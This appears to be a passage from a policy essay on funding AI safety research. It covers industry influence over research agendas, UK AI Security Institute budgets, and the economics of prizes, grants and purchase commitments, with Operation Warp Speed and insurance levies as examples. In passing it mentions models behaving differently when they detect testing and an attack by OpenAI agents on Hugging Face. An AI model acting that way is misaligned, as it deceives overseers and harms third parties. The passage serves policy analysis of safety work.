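The best evidence on how company funding affects research topics comes from other industries. Fabbri, Lai, Grundy and Bero (2018) reviewed 36 studies in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*. Nineteen compared research topics by funder and found that industry tended to favour work on things it could sell. Seven used internal company documents, which showed firms funding topics that would support their positions in court or in policy debates. Most of the comparisons can't show that the money changed what scientists wanted to study, since a company can pick scientists who already prefer the subjects it favours. For a government that cares about the direction of research, the effect is much the same either way.

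The evidence on AI is thinner. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. At four leading universities, more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace had taken money from big technology companies. This shows that the companies have an opportunity to influence research, but not that they have used it. Another reason for caution is that, in the paper count by Strauss and colleagues, universities neglected high-stakes problems with products in use almost as much as companies did.

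Defenders of joint programmes reply that alignment researchers need companies' models, and that turning down their money would mean less research. The Alignment Project has £27 million with OpenAI's money and would have had £21.4 million without it. If 10% of the smaller sum would have gone to work that companies would have done anyway, it would have funded about £19.3 million of new research. The larger sum funds more than that unless the share of such work rises above about 29%. By this rough calculation, a government can tolerate a little company influence over the agenda, but a lot would reduce new research by more than the donation adds.

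Irving thinks safety work inside AI companies covers a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because researchers there do what their access makes easy, and partly because of shared tastes and groupthink. His account suggests protecting projects that try other strategies, since that is where independent researchers are most useful. If companies help write a public programme's agenda, the programme may end up paying for more of what they already do.

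The government could reduce the risk by collecting several years of company contributions in advance, keeping donors away from unpublished applications, and guaranteeing in each contract that researchers can publish without a company's permission. It could also publish how much each donor gives, as the Alignment Project has done for OpenAI but not for most other donors.

Replacing companies with philanthropists would not fully solve the problem. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such philanthropic funding depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. If those companies lose value, philanthropic budgets for safety could therefore shrink just when the companies themselves are looking for savings. Tax revenue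 depends much less on how a few AI firms perform.

### Political drift

Ministers also have priorities for state AI institutes. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

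Some later appointments fitted that description. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, former head of AI at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had taken over, and judged that this would cement the focus on national security. But he has since returned to GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) names his successor as Henry de Zoete, a technology adviser and entrepreneur who helped set up AISI.

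AISI continued to work on alignment after it changed its name. It launched the Alignment Project five months later, though it described the dangers as risks to "collective security". A new name is therefore weak evidence that an institute's priorities have shifted, and its budget is a better guide.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a more worrying case. Its employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw its funding unless it focused on defence, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down*. If the allegation is true, one minister tried to redirect a whole research institute. Defence work can include safety research, as DARPA's verified helicopter software did, but a defence ministry has little reason to pay for most alignment work.

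The October 2026 package shows what the present government favours. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the individual items and got £621 million, a total that the government itself did not publish. Grouped by purpose, they look like this:

| Purpose | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute: testing, research and standards | 120 | 19% |
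| Biosecurity, including the AI Biosecurity Lab | 165 | 27% |
| Cyber defence | 130 | 21% |
| British AI companies, chip design, procurement, local partnerships and an AI prize | 183 | 29% |
| Research on AI and the economy | 23 | 4% |

Other sources give different totals. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the package at around £600 million. After the full Budget was published, Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put the total for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million.

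The government can fairly describe two thirds of the listed money as security funding, but most of that share pays for using AI to defend people against germs and hackers. This work is valuable, but it does not make AI systems themselves more reliable or easier to control. Only AISI's £120 million is clearly for that purpose, and some of it will go to routine testing. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily think safety research had received five times as much as it did.

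A single item can also serve more than one of these aims. The £60 million National Cyber Shield, for example, includes a £25 million fund for British AI and cybersecurity innovators. If officials have to choose between the best defence and a promising British supplier, the fund's purpose gives them a reason to prefer the supplier.

The UK government is putting far more money into domestic AI than into AISI. The minister who described AISI's early access to models told the Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in "sovereign AI capabilities", with £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. That is more than four times the £360 million that AISI will have for the four years from 2026/27 if it spends all the new money in that time, though the two sums may not cover exactly the same years. Much of the £1.6 billion will pay for capability research or for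 computing that anyone can use.

Companies neglect safety research that they can't sell, and politicians may also neglect it because its results are hard to show to voters. A minister can visit a chip company and count its jobs before the next election, while the most visible result of a successful alignment project may be a theorem.

A recent reorganisation could help, because AISI no longer shares a department with officials whose job is to make the AI industry grow. Computer Weekly reports that AISI has moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while the unit that invests in British AI companies has gone to the new business department. But AISI is now much closer to the prime minister, whose priorities can change within a week. Parliament could make drift easier to spot by requiring AISI to publish its annual spending on alignment, control, misuse and routine testing, and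 the share of each that goes to outside researchers.

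## Choosing an instrument for each kind of safety work

Economists have compared prizes, contracts, grants and patents for decades. They find that the best choice depends mostly on what the funder knows before the work starts and what it can check afterwards, so their findings apply to AI safety as well as to vaccines or fighter jets.

### What the funder knows

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to sell an invention for a fixed period. *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compared patents with prizes and research contracts. According to Williams's summary in *Innovation inducement prizes*, Wright found that a prize or contract is usually better than a patent if the government and the researchers both know what a project will cost and what it is worth. A patent holder charges more than each copy costs to make, so some people who would benefit go without. The taxes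 that fund prizes and contracts also do some damage, but they spread it over the whole economy.

The best choice of instrument can change if researchers know more than the government about which ideas are good and the government has to set its terms in advance. A company that develops a useless invention loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to drop bad ideas without the government having to judge them.

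This advantage of patents is weak in AI safety because the people safety research protects are often not the ones who buy it. A public funder therefore has to do much of the screening itself.

Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, treat choosing a project and choosing a team as separate problems. If the funder knows that a project is worth doing but not who can do it most cheaply, it can auction the contract. If only one team is qualified, a prize equal to the project's value to society works well, because the team then gains exactly what society gains. If there are several teams and speed matters, the best arrangement combines fixed payments with prizes.

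Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, recommend prizes when a buyer can state what it needs but doesn't know which technology will provide it. The less likely the research is to pay off for the researchers, the more of the risk the buyer should take on, by covering costs early or guaranteeing a payment.

### Why grants work without a guarantee

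A funder can offer a prize for something it already knows it needs, but not for an idea nobody has had yet. Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, call such ideas scarce and use them to explain why governments give so many research grants, even though a researcher could take the money and not do the work.

In their model, a researcher who fails to deliver gets no more grants. The researcher therefore does the work only if future grants are worth more than the money saved by doing nothing:

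cost of the work ≤ grant × λ / (λ + r)

Here λ is the number of fundable ideas the researcher has per year, and r is the interest rate. Suppose a project costs £300,000, the grant is £330,000 and the interest rate is 5%. The researcher will do the work if λ is at least 0.5, or one fundable idea every two years. Researchers with fewer ideas have less to lose, so they are more likely to take the money without doing the work.

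The result depends on the programme staying open. A 20% chance each year that it closes has the same effect as adding 20 percentage points to the interest rate. The researcher would then need 2.5 good ideas a year. Most researchers also care about their reputation and like their work, so few would behave this way. But the model gives another reason to regret that Britain's Alignment Project cancelled its second round.

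Maurer and Scotchmer assume that honest work succeeds, and note that their argument needs changes if honest work can fail. Most good ideas in alignment research will probably fail. A funder should therefore check whether researchers did the work and reported it properly, rather than stop funding everyone whose idea turned out to be wrong.

### Prizes with a contract attached

Many inventions are useful only once someone manufactures them. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020) ask in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* whether the buyer should reward the inventor with cash or with the contract to make the product.

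If the buyer can see each firm's production costs, cash is the better reward for the inventor. The buyer pays the inventor a prize and gives the production contract to the cheapest manufacturer. But firms usually know their costs better than the buyer does, and in that case the contract should be the main reward. Suppose the inventor can make the product for £10.1 million and a rival can make it for £10 million. Choosing the inventor wastes only £100,000, while the prospect of a profitable contract may have given the inventor a much larger incentive to work hard.

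Che and colleagues would favour the inventor when the invention is good and put it at a disadvantage when the invention is poor. The buyer should add a cash prize only if

β > 1

where β is the benefit to the buyer, through greater effort, of promising the inventor one more pound for an invention of that quality. β rises with quality, so only very good inventions earn cash. Cash also becomes more useful if the manufacturing contract would bring little profit.

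Chile and South Korea already do part of this by giving the company that proposed a project extra points in the tender for it. A buyer of safety products could do the same.

### Five questions for a funder

Most of this theory comes down to five questions:

1. Can the funder specify success in advance? If not, it can't write a fair prize or purchase contract, and has to pay for people's time.
2. Can somebody check the result cheaply? If checking is expensive, the funder should test a few selected teams and not hold an open contest.
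3. Does the funder know who is best placed to do the work? If so, it can hire them. If not, it gains more from letting anyone try.
4. Can teams pay their own way until they have a result? If not, a prize will exclude them unless the funder also pays some of their costs early.
5. Will anyone use the result? If so, the funder can pay according to use. If not, the reward has to cover the whole cost.

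A 1992 American contest for an efficient refrigerator shows what the last question adds. A group of electricity companies offered $30 million, most of it conditional on sales. Whirlpool met the technical standard and won the competition, but by Maurer and Scotchmer's account it sold about 200,000 of the required 250,000 refrigerators, so the sponsors did not pay the prize. A prize based only on the technical standard would have rewarded a product that too few people wanted.

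### A theorem about a learning system

A prize would suit a funder who wants a proof that a certain training method can't produce a model that behaves well only while it is being monitored. Once somebody has written this as a precise mathematical statement, a computer can check a proof at almost no cost. The funder doesn't know who will find the proof, which could come from a professor, a student or an AI company. Teams need time and some AI credits but no laboratory, so most can cover their own costs. A prize also doesn't require a buyer for the theorem, which is unlikely to have one.

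An open prize fits all of this. It should reward a disproof too, since learning that the method can fail is just as useful. It also should have no early deadline. In 1879 the Berlin Academy offered a prize for confirming Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, and Heinrich Hertz succeeded long after the offer had expired.

However, most of the budget should probably go towards finding the right statement to prove, since AI companies may supply the proof without a prize. The funder could give small grants for writing statements, publish the drafts, and pay anyone who finds a definition in them that makes the theorem trivial. The prize for the proof can then be fairly small.

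### A device that verifies what a chip is running

A funder can specify most of what this device has to do, such as detecting a hidden training run of a certain size. Testing it is expensive because a red team has to spend months trying to defeat it. The funder can name a few companies and university groups that understand the hardware, but it doesn't know whose design will work. Start-ups can't afford to develop it. Large chipmakers can, but they have little reason to unless a law or an international agreement creates customers.

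The US Air Force had a similar problem. Until the 1970s it usually chose one company based on a written proposal, and critics attacked the resulting cost overruns. It then began paying two companies to build prototypes and comparing the aircraft in flight. This led to the F-16 and F-18 fighters.

A safety funder could pay for prototypes of several designs. If each design fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n designs works is 1 − pⁿ. With a 75% chance of failure, three designs give a 58% chance of at least one success, and six give 82%. The designs should differ as much as possible, because one attack could defeat several similar ones.

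The funder should then promise to buy the device, with some preference for the winning designer. The promise has to be large to repay the cost of development. Suppose the government needs 2,500 devices for its own supercomputer, another manufacturer offers them at £5,000 each, and the government treats the designer's bid as 10% lower than it is. The designer can win with a price of up to about £5,550, so the preference is worth at most £1.4 million, which would not cover £20 million of development. Until more governments join the purchase, the funder has to cover most of the development cost through early payments and a cash prize.

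A public funder could also keep a reward open for anyone who defeats the finished device. RSA, a security company, once offered prizes for factoring large numbers like those that protected its customers' data. Each unclaimed prize gave RSA more confidence in its product.

### Tools for reading models' internals

For now, a funder can define success for an interpretability tool only on models with planted behaviour. The funder knows some of the strongest groups, but a newcomer may have a better method. Few groups outside the AI companies can pay for the chips this work needs. Other researchers would use a good tool immediately, and auditors might use it later.

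The best start is to spread grants and computing power over several methods. Maurer and Scotchmer point out that a public funder can move money between approaches as results come in, whereas rival companies have reasons to hide what they learn. In their example, nuclear fusion, funders around the world shifted towards Soviet reactors called tokamaks after these did well in the 1960s, and by 1972 other countries had built or begun at least 17. They see this as a sensible response to shared evidence. It could also be a warning against too many funders crowding into one approach, since 30 years later nobody had shown that tokamaks, or any other approach, could produce useful power.

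Deciding when to move funding is difficult because researchers often know more about their early results than the funder does. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) studies a researcher who may hide a promising result or invent one. In its model, the best contract ignores reported findings and pays only for final success, with bonuses that depend on when it comes. An interpretability funder often can't define final success, so it can't use this contract, but it can avoid relying on researchers' own reports by testing every team on the same models with hidden planted behaviour.

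Once many groups want the same software, a focused research organization (FRO) can build and maintain it.

### Open-ended work on what alignment requires

Some researchers are still trying to work out what it would mean for a very capable AI system to be aligned, and which problems need solving first. A funder can't specify what success in this work would look like, and even experts may disagree for years about whether a paper was important. The funder knows who has done good work before but not who will have the next good idea. Few people can work on such questions for long without a salary, and only other researchers use the results.

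For open-ended research, the funder should support people over several rounds, starting with small amounts. NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts, which paid for speculative ideas about space propulsion, spent about $4 million a year. It offered up to $75,000 to explore an idea and then up to $500,000 to test the better ones. The results were mixed. NASA took up one proposal, for a magnetic sail pushed by the solar wind, while critics said another contradicted known physics. The funder has to accept some embarrassing failures, and small first grants limit the money lost on them.

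Long-term posts at a state AI institute or a university would suit people who have already shown good judgement. Prizes for completed work can add recognition, but they don't give researchers an income while they are doing the work.

| Task | Can the funder specify success? | Is it cheap to check? | Does the funder know who is best placed? | Can teams pay their own way? | Will anyone use it? | Best instrument |
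|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem about a learning system | Yes, after someone writes the statement | Yes | No | Mostly | Researchers | Small grants for statements, then an open prize |
| Device that verifies what a chip is running | Mostly | No | Partly | Only large firms | Only with a law or agreement | Mission agency pays for prototypes, then a purchase commitment |
| Tools for reading models' internals | Only for planted behaviour | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Researchers now, perhaps auditors later | Grants and computing power, then an FRO |
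| Open-ended alignment research | No | No | Only from past work | No | Researchers | Repeated grants and long-term posts |

The best instrument for a kind of safety work can change. For example, if interpretability researchers agree on a good test for ordinary models, a prize or purchase commitment will become much more practical.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, is the best-known case of push and pull funding working together. It began in May 2020 with about $10 billion, and its budget grew to roughly $18 billion by the end of the year. The government backed six main vaccines based on three technologies, and paid for factories to start production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

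The American government gave vaccine companies different deals. Moderna had never brought a product to market, so the government committed up to $955 million for development and about $1.5 billion for the first 100 million doses. Pfizer could afford its own trials and turned down American development money. It instead accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, to be paid only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Its German partner, BioNTech, received up to €375 million from the German government.

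American regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, seven months after the programme began. In trials, each prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine followed in February 2021. The programme had aimed for 300 million doses by January, but companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. The government had also committed up to $4.9 billion to vaccines from AstraZeneca, Novavax, and Sanofi and GSK, none of which Americans could get in the first year. This expense came from backing several candidates at once, and it was small compared with the cost of a longer pandemic.

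The programme deserves only part of the credit. Scientists had studied coronaviruses and the new vaccine technology for years, and Pfizer might have succeeded with a smaller order.

AI safety lacks several of the conditions that helped Covid-19 vaccine development. Regulators had told companies that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases, and the disease was so common that Pfizer's main result needed only 170 infections. Nobody can measure protection against a rare AI catastrophe by counting catastrophes. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which a virus can't do. And most safety research lacks the assured customer that vaccine makers had in the government, which intended to offer every adult a dose.

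Verification hardware and secure software come closest to meeting these conditions, since a red team can test them and a government can buy them. But Warp Speed's $18 billion is about 45 times annual public spending on all AI safety research, which is roughly estimated at $400 million.

### Whether rules would do more

All five instruments face the objection that public money can't compete with profit. A rule that redirected an amount equal to 1% of the four biggest technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026 would provide about $7.3 billion for safety, roughly three times what governments and philanthropists together are likely to spend. On this view, governments should instead change how companies spend their own budgets, through regulation, legal liability or compulsory insurance.

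The objection is largely right about scale, and it fits the research on clean energy, where the best policy combined a subsidy with a tax on harm. But each alternative has its own difficulties.

Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, which could bankrupt the company responsible. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents that show a risk of much larger ones. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that this would work, because courts would have to guess how closely a small accident was related to a possible catastrophe, and companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety research.

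Insurers can demand safety measures, inspect their customers and pay for research. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. Insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout's later article therefore favours compulsory cover for catastrophic risks only, ideally from one specialised insurer that the main AI developers own together.

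Regulators can order a company to run a test or hire a safety team, but they have more trouble making it produce good ideas. A company that must spend 1% of its budget on safety has a strong incentive to relabel existing work as safety work.

### A levy that pays for research

Trout's 2024 proposal combines insurance with research funding. Developers of the largest models would pay the government a fee for each training run, and the government would cover damage from disasters that private insurers can't cover. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000 per run, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $1 billion. The revenue therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows.

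Trout would get the number from a regular survey of independent experts and developers. Respondents would earn more if their answer proved more common than the group had predicted, which in theory rewards honesty. The government could leave out a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee. He contrasts this with American nuclear power, where the government based fees on a plant's maximum output, so an operator could not lower its fee by being more careful once the plant was built.

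The government would then use the fees to match what developers gave to safety projects of their choice. Under the matching rule, called quadratic financing, a project receives

total funding = (√a + √b + √c + …)²

where a, b, c and so on are the individual contributions. If one company gives $5 million, the project gets $5 million and no public money. If five companies give $1 million each, it gets $25 million.

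This could fund the $10 million monitoring method that is worth $4 million to each of five companies but that none would pay for alone. Each would have to give only $400,000, and the levy would supply the other $8 million. If one company held back, the total would fall to $6.4 million and the project would fail, so each company would want to pay if it expected the others to.

The matching rule is easy to abuse when there are only a few companies. If one gives $1 million to its favourite project and four friendly rivals add $10,000 each, the project receives $1.96 million, of which $920,000 is public money. Trout would fund defences against such deals, and accepts that both the survey and the matching rule need more testing.

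Matching also leaves the choice of projects to companies. Maurer and Scotchmer see this as an advantage, because a company spending its own money won't support an idea it knows to be bad. But a company also won't contribute to research that could embarrass it in court, such as building misbehaving models in order to study them, and without a company's contribution that research gets no matching funds. A government that adopted the levy should therefore reserve part of the revenue for ordinary grants to independent researchers.

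Public funding can also do things that rules can't. A regulator can't require companies to use a safety method that nobody has invented, or enforce a limit on training that nobody can verify. Trout similarly thinks regulation in general will be much easier to write once good risk models and safety designs exist. Funding can pay for developing these methods before lawmakers agree on a rule. It can also pay researchers outside AI companies to publish their findings, which developers can use even in countries with no such rule.
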